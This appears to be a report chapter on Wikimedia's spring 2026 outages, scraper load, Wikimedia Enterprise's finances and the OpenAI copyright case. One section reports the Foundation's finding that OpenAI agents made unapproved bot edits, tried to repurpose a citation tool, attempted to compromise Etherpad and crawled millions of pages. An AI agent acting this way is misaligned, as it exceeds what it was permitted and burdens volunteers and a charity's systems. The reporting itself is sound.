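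## Three service failures in spring 2026

Three Wikimedia services failed in spring 2026 without anyone falsifying a fact about an entity, unlike in the earlier cases, where the services worked but delivered something false or slanted. On 5 March, Wikimedia Foundation staff accidentally triggered an old malicious script, and engineers disabled editing on every Wikimedia site. In March and April, the service that matches rows of a dataset to Wikidata items returned errors. In May, the Wikidata Query Service, which answers questions that span many items, partly failed for almost four days.

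### How staff set off an old script

Anyone with a Wikimedia account can keep a page of code that runs in their browser whenever they open a page on the site. Volunteers write these user scripts to add buttons and shortcuts to their editing tools. Each wiki also has a page of code that runs for everyone who visits, and on English Wikipedia only 15 people may change that page. A script has the permissions of whoever runs it, so a malicious script can do much more damage in a staff member's browser than in an ordinary editor's.

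On 5 March, Foundation staff were reviewing the security of these scripts. Volunteers worked out the rest of what happened from the public edit history and posted their findings on Wikimedia Phabricator (2026), where engineers and volunteers track faults. A staff account with wide powers on all the wikis had loaded hundreds of volunteers' scripts, with the note "testing userjs loads". One of the scripts had been on a Russian Wikipedia user's page, unused, since 2024. A volunteer wrote in Wikimedia Phabricator's *The wikis are currently read-only* that vandals had used this script in 2023 to attack two independent Russian-language wikis.

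The script copied itself into the code pages of people who ran it and, where their permissions allowed, tried to copy itself into the page that runs for everybody. It spread on Meta-Wiki, where volunteers from all the projects coordinate their work. Accounts with advanced permissions began posting "closing the project" in Russian on page after page. The Signpost (2026) reported in its 10 March issue that some volunteers feared a government attack, but a Foundation manager told them there was no reason to suspect any outsider.

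A volunteer noticed at 15:32 UTC that edits were failing. According to the status log in Pingoru's *Wikis were in read only mode* (2026), engineers were investigating at 15:36, identified the cause at 16:11 and reported at 17:09 that editing worked again, so the lock lasted a little over an hour and a half. The Foundation said in its official statement, reproduced in a post in *Wikipedia hit by self-propagating JavaScript worm that vandalized pages* (2026), that the lock lasted about two hours and the code was active for 23 minutes. Engineers kept user scripts switched off for most of the day.

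The technology site BleepingComputer estimated that the script changed about 3,996 pages and replaced the code pages of roughly 85 users, according to VPNCentral's *Wikipedia briefly locked editing after malicious JavaScript worm vandalized Meta-Wiki*. The Foundation said the deletions were on Meta-Wiki, so the script probably did not damage encyclopedia articles or Wikidata items. Staff undid the damage without restoring the database from a backup, and no saved edits were lost.

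Part of this was luck. The Signpost found that the script could not reach the databases that hold private data, but the script also tried to fetch more code from an outside address that no longer worked. If the address had worked, whoever controlled it could have run any code they chose in the browsers of people with extensive powers.

At usual editing rates, the lock also held back about 33,000 edits on Wikipedia and a similar number on Wikidata. Programs could still read most pages, so the lock would have had little effect on search engines and chatbots. But if somebody had put a false death date into an article at 15:31, no patroller could have removed it before 17:09. The false report of Sam Altman's death stood for 42 minutes, less than half as long. For the rest of the day, patrollers also had to work without any user scripts they relied on.

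Several volunteers objected that the Foundation had switched off user scripts on every wiki when only Meta-Wiki was affected. Another replied that if the code had reached a steward, a volunteer with powers on all the wikis, it could have spread everywhere. One volunteer asked the Foundation to examine the other scripts that the staff account had run, which the volunteer counted in the thousands, because one of them might have stolen logins without leaving a visible trace. Another volunteer thought such a theft extremely unlikely but worth checking for, and the discussion continued in a private ticket.

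One commenter pointed out that the Foundation had for years not required a second login step to change the code that runs for every user. Later, some scripts that used outside map services stopped working, apparently because the Foundation had restricted which sites user scripts may contact.

### Why a crawler costs more than a reader

Automated traffic led to the other two failures. In May the load overwhelmed a service, and in March and April the limits engineers had set to control such load caused the trouble.

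Wikimedia has two main data centres and five smaller caching centres, which keep copies of recently read pages close to readers. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's 2025 slides, *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*, people view about 25 billion pages a month and the network can absorb large spikes in traffic. If a nearby caching centre has the page a reader wants, it can send the page with little work. Otherwise the request goes to a main data centre, which has to do more work.

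People tend to read the same pages. If 1,000 people open the article on Douglas Adams in one day, the cache can serve nearly all of those requests. A crawler that opens 1,000 obscure pages once each may send all 1,000 requests to the main data centre, because nobody has read those pages recently. An identity check can have the same effect, because an item like the one for the younger Ruth Calder, the software-firm owner, is unlikely to be in any cache when a program requests it.

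In April 2025 the Foundation reported that bots made up about 35% of page views but at least 65% of its most expensive traffic. By those figures, the average bot page view produced about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as the average human one. The Signpost (2025), reprinting the Foundation's post, explained that engineers had noticed during a system migration that only a fraction of the expensive requests came from software that ran the page's JavaScript, as a web browser does. A crawler that ran the JavaScript could have been counted as a person, which is one reason to treat the 65% as a minimum.

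Bandwidth used for downloading images, video and other multimedia from Wikimedia had also grown by 50% since January 2024, according to heise online's *AI scrapers strain Wikipedia*, and the Foundation blamed crawlers gathering material to train AI. The crawlers also visited Wikimedia's bug tracker and code review site. When the Foundation complained about bot traffic again in October 2026, it still cited the 50% increase.

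Caching protects the query service even less. Thousands of people request the same article, but few search for every Costa Rican bank that was founded before 1950 and has a website, so the database usually has to compute the answer from scratch.

### The limits that broke OpenRefine's matching

OpenRefine is a free program for cleaning up messy tables. Its users can match a column of names to Wikidata items, using a reconciliation service that has come already set up since 2018. *Wikidata rate limiting and reconciliation service* (Magdinier, 2026) reports that 44% of respondents to OpenRefine's 2024 user survey used this service and 25% called themselves Wikimedians. At least 19% therefore used it without calling themselves Wikimedians.

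Suppose a library has a spreadsheet of 300 people who wrote flood reports, and one of them is Ruth Calder. OpenRefine sends the names to the reconciliation service in batches. The service searches Wikidata for items with a matching label, compares any other columns the librarian has chosen, such as year of birth, and returns a scored list of candidates. If the list for Calder includes a hydrologist of that name, the librarian confirms or rejects the match. Everyone on the default setting uses the same service, so their requests can reach Wikidata looking like traffic from one very busy program.

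In spring 2026, Wikimedia's engineers tightened the limits on how many requests a program may send. Over several weeks, users reported errors and incomplete results. The stricter limits had probably triggered bugs in the reconciliation service and OpenRefine, according to a reply in *Error while reconciliating*, a thread on the OpenRefine forum. One user in the thread remembered the same error from late 2025, when it went away after a week.

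Wikimedia Phabricator's *Intermittent errors from Wikidata reconciliation service* lists the error messages people saw, including "403 Forbidden" and a message that OpenRefine had received fewer results than it requested. In *Add columns from reconciled values not working via Wikidata*, a developer ran a separate copy of the service and confirmed that the 403 came from Wikidata. Websites normally refuse excess requests with a different code, 429, which means that a program should slow down and try again, whereas a 403 gives no indication that waiting will help.

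A user in the same thread found that matching worked on some days and produced mostly errors on others, and that the errors always appeared when matching on several properties at once, such as a name and an ID number. If that was typical, the more careful matches failed most often, perhaps because they need more requests per row. A cataloguer in a hurry might then match on the name alone and confuse the two Ruth Calders.

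An incomplete result is riskier than an error message, which at least warns the user, because a blank row can mean either that Wikidata has no such person or that the request got no answer. OpenRefine can create new Wikidata items for unmatched rows, so a user who mistook a refused request for a missing entry could create a second item for the hydrologist.

The failure was hard to fix partly because no one clearly owned the service. OpenRefine distributed it as the default, but it ran as a separate program on Wikimedia's hosting for volunteers' tools. It also depended on Wikidata's interfaces, whose limits Wikimedia's engineers set. Users reported faults on OpenRefine's forum and in both OpenRefine's and Wikimedia's issue trackers. Forum members pointed out that OpenRefine only passed requests on, and one expected to wait for "the Wikidata folks". The ticket on Wikimedia's side was marked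 "Needs Triage", meaning nobody had yet given it a priority. Years earlier, someone had already asked in a Wikimedia Phabricator ticket where the service should be hosted and what programming language its developers should use.

In mid-April a forum post advised users to switch to another address for the same service. By 16 April, OpenRefine's advisory committee considered the fault resolved and planned to watch for further errors for a week, according to OpenRefine (2026). The committee also asked for a formal position on the service's status and ownership. Magdinier, the project manager, published the post-mortem on 22 April, which included a section on who was responsible for what.

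### Others caught by the limits

The limits depend on programs identifying themselves with a user agent, a label in the request that names the program and gives a contact address. Wikimedia requires automated programs to set one. Engineers had made exceptions for some users of the query service whose software could not easily do so, but planned to end them at the start of 2026. In a discussion of the plan on Wikimedia Phabricator, an engineer argued that the difficulty could be overcome and that anyone who needed longer could negotiate an extension.

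Labels let engineers block one disruptive program without affecting others. When traffic has no useful label, they have to use broader rules. In January 2026 scrapers, programs that collect data in bulk, took the query service down completely, and an engineer admitted to applying a block "hastily". The block shut out a user whose program made two requests an hour, as Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) reported. The engineer then loosened the rules.

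Identifying oneself didn't always prevent a block. The company Geneea keeps its own copy of Wikidata, which it updates with changes from the live site. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Wikidata updater from wikidata-query-rdf is blocked*, it reported that Wikimedia had been blocking its updater since about the turn of the year, even though the updater's label gave the company's name and an email address. This looks counterproductive, because a company with its own copy can query that instead of the public service. Without updates, Geneea can either accept an increasingly outdated copy or send more queries to the public service. Businesses can also pay for access.

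### Four days in May

OpenSanctions' crawler has to find out which people have held a given office, the kind of question the query service is meant to answer. The service keeps its own copy of Wikidata, and an updating program adds new edits as volunteers make them.

The trouble began on Thursday 7 May at 15:10 UTC and ended on Monday 11 May at 13:50. The Foundation filed its incident report under the date 13 May, two days after the end. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), the engineers' own working record, explains how one overload led to another:

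1. Scrapers sent large numbers of queries, and the database became so busy that many other users' queries ran out of time.
2. The service has a mechanism that turns requests away when there are too many. It began refusing the updating program as well.
3. Without new edits, the servers in the Virginia data centre fell behind the live Wikidata.
4. Wikidata's own software slows its users down when the query service lags too far behind, so requests to Wikidata itself also met limits.

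Heavy read traffic thus interfered with writes. At the peak, half of all outside requests timed out, and six servers were returning data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown. The Dallas data centre was unaffected, so two people asking the same question at the same time could have received different answers.

An outdated answer is worse for an identity check than no answer, because it looks the same as a current one. If a patroller had removed a false claim of a seat in parliament from the younger Ruth Calder's item on the Friday morning, a lagging server could still have listed her as a member that evening. A direct lookup of her QID would have shown the correction, if the request got through. The query service publishes the time of its latest update, so a program can check it and reject an answer that is too old.

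Engineers took the Virginia servers out of use for about an hour on Friday to let them catch up, but the lag grew again when the servers returned. The engineers then limited the heaviest users. They had also written a small fix to let the updating program through, but they hadn't thought through its effects and decided not to install it just before a weekend. The outage continued until Monday.

The engineers had chosen whom to limit from a sample of one in every 128 requests to all Wikimedia sites. The sample missed a scraper, which they found on Monday in the query service's own logs. Request counts don't show how much work each request causes. A program that sent 1,000 very demanding queries would appear in the sample about eight times, while one that asked for a million cached pages would appear nearly 8,000 times and cause far less work. Time-outs returned to their usual level once the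 engineers had blocked the scraper. They later lifted the limits, which had also caught legitimate users.

There had been a warning six months earlier, on 10 November 2025, when the service lagged in both data centres for more than two hours. The engineers' usual tools showed no obviously abusive traffic then either (Wikimedia Phabricator, *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10*, 2025), and they again had to search the logs.

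### What the Foundation attributed to OpenAI

Neither the incident report nor the engineers' ticket mentions OpenAI. Selena Deckelmann, the Foundation's chief product and technology officer, made the connection on 5 October, when she published the results of an investigation. Her team began investigating after reports that OpenAI's AI agents had tried to break into other organisations' services. It attributed the activity to OpenAI based on its own findings and research by three outside groups, including the AI evaluator METR.

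The Foundation said it believed that agents run by OpenAI had done three kinds of things on its sites:

| Activity | What the Foundation reported |
|---|---|
| Edits | Almost all were tests in "sandbox" areas, which general readers don't see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, probably to make it fetch data from other sites |
| Note-taking tool | Failed attempts to compromise Etherpad, which the Foundation hosts for volunteers, and to fetch data from other sites through it |
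| Traffic | Millions of automated requests, millions of pages crawled, mainly on Wikidata and the media library Wikimedia Commons, and hundreds of thousands of queries to the query service |

Nobody had sought the approval that Wikipedia requires for bots. The Foundation described the edits to the citation tool as an attempt to use Wikimedia's equipment for some unrelated task, whereas TomWikiAssist had tried to add to the encyclopedia.

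The investigation found no evidence that anyone had compromised Wikimedia's systems or data, or that agents had used its sites to coordinate. Some agents had written notes about their tasks in Etherpad, but Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the Foundation's judgement that this "did not appear to turn into coordination". The investigation did not report any false statements about people or companies either. Muncaster's *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (2026) reports that Deckelmann was concerned about "what could have occurred here" and about how much work it took to trace the activity.

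The Foundation said only that the agents' traffic "may have contributed" to the May outage. Reuters went further, reporting in Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026) that the agents' activity apparently triggered the disruption. The Foundation's cautious wording fits the evidence better, because the Foundation has not said whether the scraper that engineers found on 11 May belonged to OpenAI, or how many of the agents' queries arrived during the outage.

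Even if all of them had, hundreds of thousands of queries over 94 hours and 40 minutes would average between one every three seconds and three a second. That rate would be trivial for cached pages, but the query service lets a query run for up to a minute, so one demanding query a second could keep as many as 60 running at once. The agents' traffic could have mattered a great deal or very little, depending on what they asked.

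OpenAI did not dispute the findings. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Reuters that the company appreciated them, was working with Wikimedia to analyse the activity and would "continue to share relevant information". By late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of what it calls "misaligned agent activity". The Foundation has not said whether it was among them, but told The Register that it had found the activity through its own investigation.

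OpenAI says it spends more than $500,000 a day reviewing its records for unintended agent activity, Bot Mutiny reported. The Foundation has not said how much it has spent, but it is a charity and did not choose to run the agents. Deckelmann said that AI companies' systems should at least make it easy for website owners to identify them and decide how they may use a site. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, noted that senators from both parties had suggested a week earlier making AI companies liable for damage their agents cause.

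### A database that nobody maintains

The query service would have been fragile even without AI agents. It runs on Blazegraph, database software that has not been maintained since Amazon acquired the project in 2018, while Wikidata has gained users, edits and facts. According to the Foundation's plan for a replacement, reproduced in *New Database Back End for WDQS*, the service was having about one incident a week serious enough to break its reliability targets. By that standard, the May outage was unusual for its length but not its cause. A Foundation engineer wrote in April 2025 that the database had become increasingly unstable as it grew and that recovering from one earlier corruption had taken about 60 days.

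The earlier move of scholarly articles to a separate query service was meant to reduce the load, but it complicated queries for tools that need both parts of the data, such as Scholia, which builds profiles of researchers and their work from Wikidata. A query about a hydrologist's career and publications now has to combine two databases.

In May 2026 the Foundation's Wikidata Platform team recommended replacing Blazegraph with QLever, an open-source database, and invited comments until 25 May. It asked users to help identify important tools that would need changes, since queries that work on one database may fail or run slowly on another. The Signpost (2026) had reported on 17 February that the move was expected in summer 2027.

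An editor who uses Scholia argued in that article that the difficulty had more to do with people than with technology. Wikidata's database had slowed its growth for years, and volunteers had no established way to raise a problem of that size with the people who could fix it. The weekly incidents show that the technical limits were real, but engineers had known since 2018 that nobody was maintaining the software, and choosing a successor took eight years.

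## Selling AI companies faster access: Wikimedia Enterprise

Companies that want more than the rate limits on Wikimedia's free services allow can sign a contract with Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's commercial service. It sells a faster, tidier and more dependable supply of the same articles and Wikidata items that everyone else can read for free. The content stays free because volunteers have licensed it for anyone to reuse.

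The Wikimedia Foundation explained its reasons in an early essay, *Wikimedia Enterprise/Essay*. Search engines, voice assistants and digital maps all used Wikimedia content heavily, and each of the large companies behind them had built its own internal version of the projects to solve much the same problems. The Foundation saw this as duplicated work, and the money spent on it stayed inside the companies, so the Foundation offered to do the work once for a fee.

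### What a contract adds

Customers can download a snapshot of a whole project, request a single page on demand, or stream edits in real time as volunteers save them. The table compares Wikimedia Enterprise's two plans with what a scraper gets from the public site.

| | Scraper | Free account | Paid contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole projects | Page by page | Monthly snapshot | Up to daily snapshots |
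| Single pages | As many as the site's limits allow | 50,000 requests a month | Limits set to the customer's use |
| New edits | Repeated visits to each page | Not included | Live stream or hourly batches |
| Format | Web pages that the company has to take apart | Separate article sections, summary boxes, tables and references | The same |
| If something fails | No promise, and a risk of being blocked | Help pages and a feedback form | Up to 99% guaranteed availability and a support team |

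Wikimedia Enterprise publishes no price for the paid plan and asks companies to contact its sales staff. Its 99% availability guarantee still allows about seven hours of downtime in a 30-day month.

The free account may be enough for a small identity-checking project. The KnowPhish team, whose phishing filter relies on a list of about 20,000 brands, could fetch every brand's Wikidata item twice a month within the allowance. OpenSanctions, with more than 370,000 records from Wikidata, would need over seven months to fetch them all on the free account, so it would have to use the monthly snapshot or pay.

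Even paying customers can't query Wikimedia Enterprise for a list of people who have held a given office, because none of its three services supports searches across many items. A company has to load a snapshot into its own database and search there.

A contract lets a company learn of volunteers' corrections sooner. If a patroller removes a false website from a bank's Wikidata item, the company can get the correction from the stream almost at once, while a free user may have to wait for the next monthly snapshot.

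Wikimedia Enterprise also supplies scores with the content, including the revert-risk score and two newer ones about references. One rises when an article needs more sources, and the other rises when its existing sources are less reliable. A company could use the second to decide which biographies to treat cautiously.

### Customers, named and unnamed

The Foundation announced the service in March 2021 and opened it that October, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Enterprise*. Google became the first customer in June 2022. At the same time, Wikimedia Enterprise (2022) announced that the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that preserves copies of web pages, would have full access for free.

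On 15 January 2026, Wikipedia's 25th birthday, the service named five more companies as partners: Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, the French AI developer Mistral AI and the AI search company Perplexity. The service wrote in its *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026) that it had formalised relationships over the previous year and was now naming these partners for the first time. Some of the contracts could have been months old, though news reports described them as new deals.

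The financial terms are secret, as *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity* noted. Outsiders can't tell what each company pays, or whether it wants Wikidata, Wikipedia or both. Knowing that Amazon has a contract, for instance, doesn't show how much of Alexa's information about people comes from Wikidata.

The customer list on Wikimedia Enterprise's website now also includes Firecrawl, which collects web pages for AI developers. It doesn't include Anthropic or OpenAI, though the Foundation believes that OpenAI's agents crawled millions of its pages. Either company could still be paying, because the Foundation lets customers remain anonymous.

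### $8.3 million beside $208 million

The latest accounts cover July 2024 to June 2025, before the birthday announcement. In that year, Wikimedia Enterprise took in $8.3 million, 148% more than the year before. It ended the year with 13 commercial customers, but that count includes companies still trying the service and others that paid in kind, so fewer than 13 may have been paying money.

| Year to June 2025 | Amount |
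|---|---|
| Foundation's revenue | $208 million |
| Foundation's spending | $191 million |
| Wikimedia Enterprise's revenue | $8.3 million |
| Wikimedia Enterprise's costs | $4.4 million |
| Wikimedia Enterprise's profit | $3.9 million |

Wikimedia Enterprise supplied 4% of the Foundation's revenue, and most of the rest was donations. Enterprise's profit would pay for about a week of the Foundation's spending. The figures for the whole Foundation come from an op-ed draft in The Signpost, which took them from the audited accounts.

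Even so, one profitable year covered the roughly $3.2 million the service had lost since January 2022 and left $646,000 over. The service aimed to increase revenue by at least 10% in 2025–26, to at least about $9.1 million. Actual revenue could be much higher, because its customers include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

Donors have begun to ask why the Foundation needs their money. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia's UK Donation Plea Sparks Viral Backlash Over Its $328M Reserves* (2026) reported on 6 December that an appeal to British readers, which blamed rising hardware costs, had drawn criticism on social media from people who pointed to the Foundation's reported $328 million in assets. That would cover roughly 20 months of spending at the 2024–25 rate if the Foundation could spend all of it. But assets are not the same as reserves, because a charity's assets can include equipment and money it has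 already promised to others.

The critics are right that Wikipedia is in no danger of closing next month. The Foundation answers that infrastructure, security and automated traffic cost more than they used to, and it can argue this without claiming to be poor. But if automated traffic is part of the reason for its fundraising appeal, donors can fairly ask why they should pay for that traffic when the companies that cause it could pay instead.

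### Why nobody has to pay

The Wikimedia Foundation can charge AI companies only for delivering the content, mostly because of the licences. These already allow commercial reuse without payment to the Foundation, and Wikidata's doesn't require credit. The Foundation also couldn't sell anyone exclusive use, because it doesn't own the volunteers' writing and anyone else may distribute the same text.

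A company has a reason to pay for Wikimedia Enterprise if it needs fresh, clean data every day, as a search engine does. A company training a language model has much less reason to pay, because a model that takes months to prepare can learn from a free monthly download. Wikimedia Enterprise's natural customers are therefore companies that look up facts when someone asks a question, even though the public argument about AI and Wikipedia is largely about training.

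Rate limits make free access less convenient. The Foundation now charges companies such as Google and Meta and slows down some scrapers, according to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026). One of the Foundation's technical goals for 2026–27 is to move more commercial bots onto the paid service. *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan*, a guide for volunteers (Datta, 2026), lists this alongside the goal of halving the time engineers spend fighting scrapers.

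Limits work only on programs that engineers can recognise. Wikimedia blocked Geneea's clearly labelled updater, but a scraper that looks like thousands of separate readers may escape. Stricter limits could push companies that identify themselves towards a contract, but they could also give other companies more reason to disguise their scrapers. Wikimedia Enterprise reports that its contracts have already reduced the burden of scraping, but gives no figure.

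Reputation is the remaining source of pressure on AI companies to pay. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, has said that he is happy for AI models to train on Wikipedia but that their developers should pay a fair share of the costs they impose. The Signpost reported that he added, at a Reuters conference in December 2025, that the public's small donations were not meant to subsidise AI companies. The birthday announcement rewarded five companies with favourable publicity. But companies can pay anonymously, which weakens the threat of bad publicity, because a critic who names a company for not paying may be wrong.

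### Fewer readers, fewer donors and editors

Wikipedia also depends on readers, some of whom donate or start editing. In October 2025 the Foundation said human page views had been about 8% lower in recent months than in the same months of 2024. It attributed the fall to chatbots and to search engines that answer questions on their own pages, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*.

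The Foundation calculated the 8% fall in human visits after it noticed an odd surge of apparently human visits. It found that much of the surge came from bots built to look like people, and recounted the visits from March to August 2025. If similar bots went unnoticed in 2024, that year's total is too high and the real fall was smaller than 8%.

In *Wikipedia at 25: A Wake-Up Call*, Christophe Henner (2026), a former chair of the Foundation's board, calculated that page views had fallen 9% since 2016 while the internet had grown 83%. If his count and the Foundation's are comparable, views hardly changed between 2016 and 2024, and nearly all of the decline happened in 2025. Wikipedia had been falling behind the rest of the internet for years before chatbots could have been the cause.

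A more recent University of Washington paper found that Google's AI Overviews reduced the visits that search engines send to Wikipedia by about 5%, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026). Google disputes the paper's method. Nearly 90% of Wikipedia's visitors have historically come through Google, so a 5% loss there would mean about 4.5% fewer visits overall. That is more than half of the 8% drop, though the two figures may cover different periods and count different things.

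The Wikimedia Foundation's draft plan for 2026–27 calls the decline structural, not temporary. Datta reports that the Foundation would count it a success if page views from Google fell by less than 10% by the end of December.

The draft plan also estimates how many people take each step from reading to supporting the site:

| Group | Estimated number | Share of readers |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly readers | 1.5 billion | 100% |
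| Donors | 7.7 million | 0.51% |
| Editors | 273,000 | 0.02% |

If Wikipedia had 8% fewer readers and the same shares of them donated and edited, it would lose about 616,000 donors and 22,000 editors. An 8% fall in donations would cost the Foundation up to $16 million a year, nearly twice what Wikimedia Enterprise took in.

That is probably the upper end. Page views don't measure the number of readers, and someone who used to open an article for one date and leave was never very likely to donate or edit. The Signpost reported that the Foundation's revenue reached a record in the year to June 2025, so donors had not yet stopped giving in large numbers, although that year ended before the October announcement. Lyu and colleagues also found inconclusive evidence on editing for the year after ChatGPT's launch.

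The worry about editors is still more serious, because larger contracts can make up for lost donations but can't replace lost patrollers. If nobody is watching the deputy energy minister's item when someone adds a false end date for his term, the paid stream will quickly deliver that date to customers.

For this reason the Foundation wants companies to send it visitors as well as money. Its technical goals include developing guidelines for crediting Wikipedia, measuring how many visitors come from sites that follow them, and persuading at least four companies to feature its content prominently with proper credit. Wikimedia Enterprise reports that contracts help it argue for this, though arguing for credit is weaker than requiring it. The Foundation has little leverage to seek credit for Wikidata, because Wikidata's licence waives it.

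### Unpaid writers and influential customers

Volunteers receive nothing when the Foundation sells faster access to their work. The Foundation can reply that it sells a service, that the licences volunteers accepted allow commercial use, and that the money supports the sites they write for. This is a good answer for the text, but a less complete one for the realtime stream and the risk scores, whose value comes from volunteers continuing to revert bad edits.

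Sharing the profit with editors would achieve little. An equal split of the $3.9 million among the plan's 273,000 editors would give each about $14, and paying per edit would reward people for making more edits, including AI-written ones.

Spending on volunteers as a group is a more practical demand. The July 2026 op-ed in The Signpost asked the Foundation to spend 25% of its income on the community. That would be roughly $48–52 million a year, more than 12 times Wikimedia Enterprise's profit, so most of it would have to come from donations. The Foundation had recently disbanded Community Tech, a team that built tools volunteers had asked for, The Signpost reported in June.

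Critics also fear that large customers will gain influence. *Mining the commons*, an article in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, defends charging companies as the least that reciprocity requires. But it warns of enclosure, meaning private control of something shared, when the terms are opaque and concentrated and the community has no meaningful say in them. The terms of the January 2026 contracts are opaque and concentrated, so outsiders can't judge whether the community has that say.

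As a safeguard, the Foundation's policy caps Wikimedia Enterprise's income at 30% of the Foundation's total revenue. In 2024–25, the cap would have allowed about $62 million, more than seven times the actual income. It doesn't limit any one customer's share, so a single company could in principle supply nearly all of the income. The Foundation also reviews every paying customer for human rights risks and notifies its board in advance of large or unusual agreements.

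Wikimedia Enterprise is currently too small to give a customer much power over the Foundation. If Google paid half of Enterprise's $8.3 million in revenue, a guess used only for illustration, its departure would reduce the Foundation's revenue by 2% but leave Enterprise with a small loss. Enterprise staff might hesitate to offend Google well before anyone responsible for Wikipedia did.

Google has far more leverage through search, where it decides how prominently Wikipedia appears and whether an AI Overview answers the question first. A cap on contract income does not limit that leverage. The Foundation also has to ask Google for better credit while selling it data.

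### What donors still pay for, and what reaches Wikidata

Donors don't seem to subsidise Wikimedia Enterprise's customers directly any more. The service covers its own staff and hosting, and pays a 15% charge for the Foundation's overheads. But donors still cover the cost of serving companies that take the content without a contract, and most of the cost of running the sites the content depends on. The Wikimedia Foundation's US tax return for 2024–25 lists $85.8 million for technology. All of Wikimedia Enterprise's revenue would cover less than a tenth of that.

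Another complaint is that little of the income reaches patrolling or Wikidata. Wikimedia Enterprise's financial report describes the profit as a contribution to the Wikimedia projects in general and assigns none of it to either. *Mining the commons* proposes reserving such income for smaller language editions, community governance and support for contributors.

The Foundation's technical goals for 2026–27, as Datta describes them, cover both abusive editing and the Wikidata Query Service. One system should let volunteers act on edits by persistent abusers 20% faster, and better warning signals should help administrators respond to bursts of vandalism 10% faster. The Foundation also aims to retire the old software behind the Query Service by the end of the plan year. The guide gives each goal a measure of success but no budget, so it doesn't show how much the Foundation spends on them.

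The Foundation's accounts also leave out part of what Wikidata costs, because Wikimedia Deutschland, which develops the database's software, keeps separate accounts. Wikimedia Deutschland and its fundraising company spent about €30 million in 2025 on all their activities, including €6.8 million on publicity, advertising and administration.

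## Proposals for who should pay, decide and defend

The Wikimedia Foundation can persuade AI companies to pay for faster delivery of Wikipedia and Wikidata, but it can't force them to. Lawyers, academics and legislators have proposed to change that through the courts, levies, public budgets and new duties for AI companies. Some governments have put pressure on the Foundation and its volunteers, which makes many Wikipedians wary of any plan that gives a state more say.

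### A court brief between OpenAI and the publishers

Authors and news publishers, including The New York Times, are suing OpenAI and Microsoft in a combined case before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. On 29 October 2026 the Foundation asked to file an amicus brief, advice to a court from somebody outside the case. Stein accepted it on 6 November along with 55 others, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Albanese, 2026) gave an earlier count of 26 briefs for the publishers and authors, 18 for the AI companies and eight for neither side.

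The case depends on fair use, the part of US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts consider why somebody copied a work, what kind of work it was, how much they copied and whether the copying hurt its market. Rijo (2026) explains in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* that the Foundation supported neither party because it splits the question into steps.

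| Step | OpenAI and Microsoft | Publishers | Wikimedia Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a page from a website | Lawful | Can be an infringement in itself | Not a copyright "use" at all |
| Training a model on the copy | Fair use | Infringement | Probably fair use |
| Fetching pages and reproducing them in answers | Lawful | Infringement | Probably not fair use |

The Foundation has practical reasons for defending AI training. Its sites use language models to spot illegally posted personal information and to help volunteers with edits. Wright (2026) reports in *Wikimedia Foundation Tries to Save Itself From Oblivion* that the Foundation's lawyers called both sides' positions "overbroad". Wikipedia also depends on a permissive reading of copyright law. In *Copyright Winter is Coming (to Wikipedia?)*, Sag warned that Stein's order of October 2025, which let authors pursue claims over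 ChatGPT's summaries of their novels, could also threaten thousands of Wikipedia articles that contain plot summaries.

The last step is the one that matters for openly licensed projects. Wikipedia's licence requires credit and the same open terms for adapted versions, but someone whose copying is fair use doesn't need a licence and can ignore its conditions. If Stein adopted the Foundation's view, a company whose chatbot fetched an article and repeated its wording would need the licence and would have to give credit, which the Foundation currently has to ask companies to do.

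The licence's other condition would be harder to meet. If an answer combines three sentences from Wikipedia with a paragraph from a newspaper, the chatbot's owner can't release the whole answer on Wikipedia's terms without the newspaper's permission. The owner could keep the passages apart, or leave Wikipedia out, which the Foundation doesn't want.

The ruling also wouldn't bring in any money, since the licence allows free commercial reuse. The Foundation couldn't easily enforce it either, because the volunteers own the copyright in what they write. One of them would have to show that a chatbot had copied her wording, and American authors have to register a work before they can sue over it.

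Most identity checks would continue as before, because copyright protects wording, not facts. It would not cover the date of death in Google's panel about Sam Altman, which was a factual claim even though it was false. Wikidata's licence sets no conditions, so a chatbot cannot breach it. A system that looked up the younger Ruth Calder, the software-firm owner in the earlier example, would not have to credit her Wikidata item, whatever the outcome of the case.

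If copying a page is not a copyright "use", no website can invoke copyright against scraping alone. The Foundation would give up little, because anyone may copy its pages anyway, but the publishers, who want to hold OpenAI liable from the moment it acquired their work, would lose one of their main arguments.

Requiring permission for retrieval could make chatbots' answers worse. If newspapers refuse or charge too much, a chatbot has to rely on forums, company websites and AI-written news, where it is easier to confuse people such as the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac with somebody else. The A.V. Club's *Wikipedia chooses the middle ground in New York Times and OpenAI lawsuit* quotes the Foundation's reply that blanket fair use "could lead to a more closed web". Publishers who earn nothing from chatbots would put more articles behind paywalls, and volunteers would have fewer sources to cite.

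Which prediction is right depends on whether publishers and AI companies can agree on licences. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, told the court that robust markets for AI training licences already exist. Sag (2026), a law professor, argues in an amicus brief that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. The United States (2026), in a filing that supports fair use for training, warned that limiting language models through a misreading of the law would hold back creative and scientific progress.

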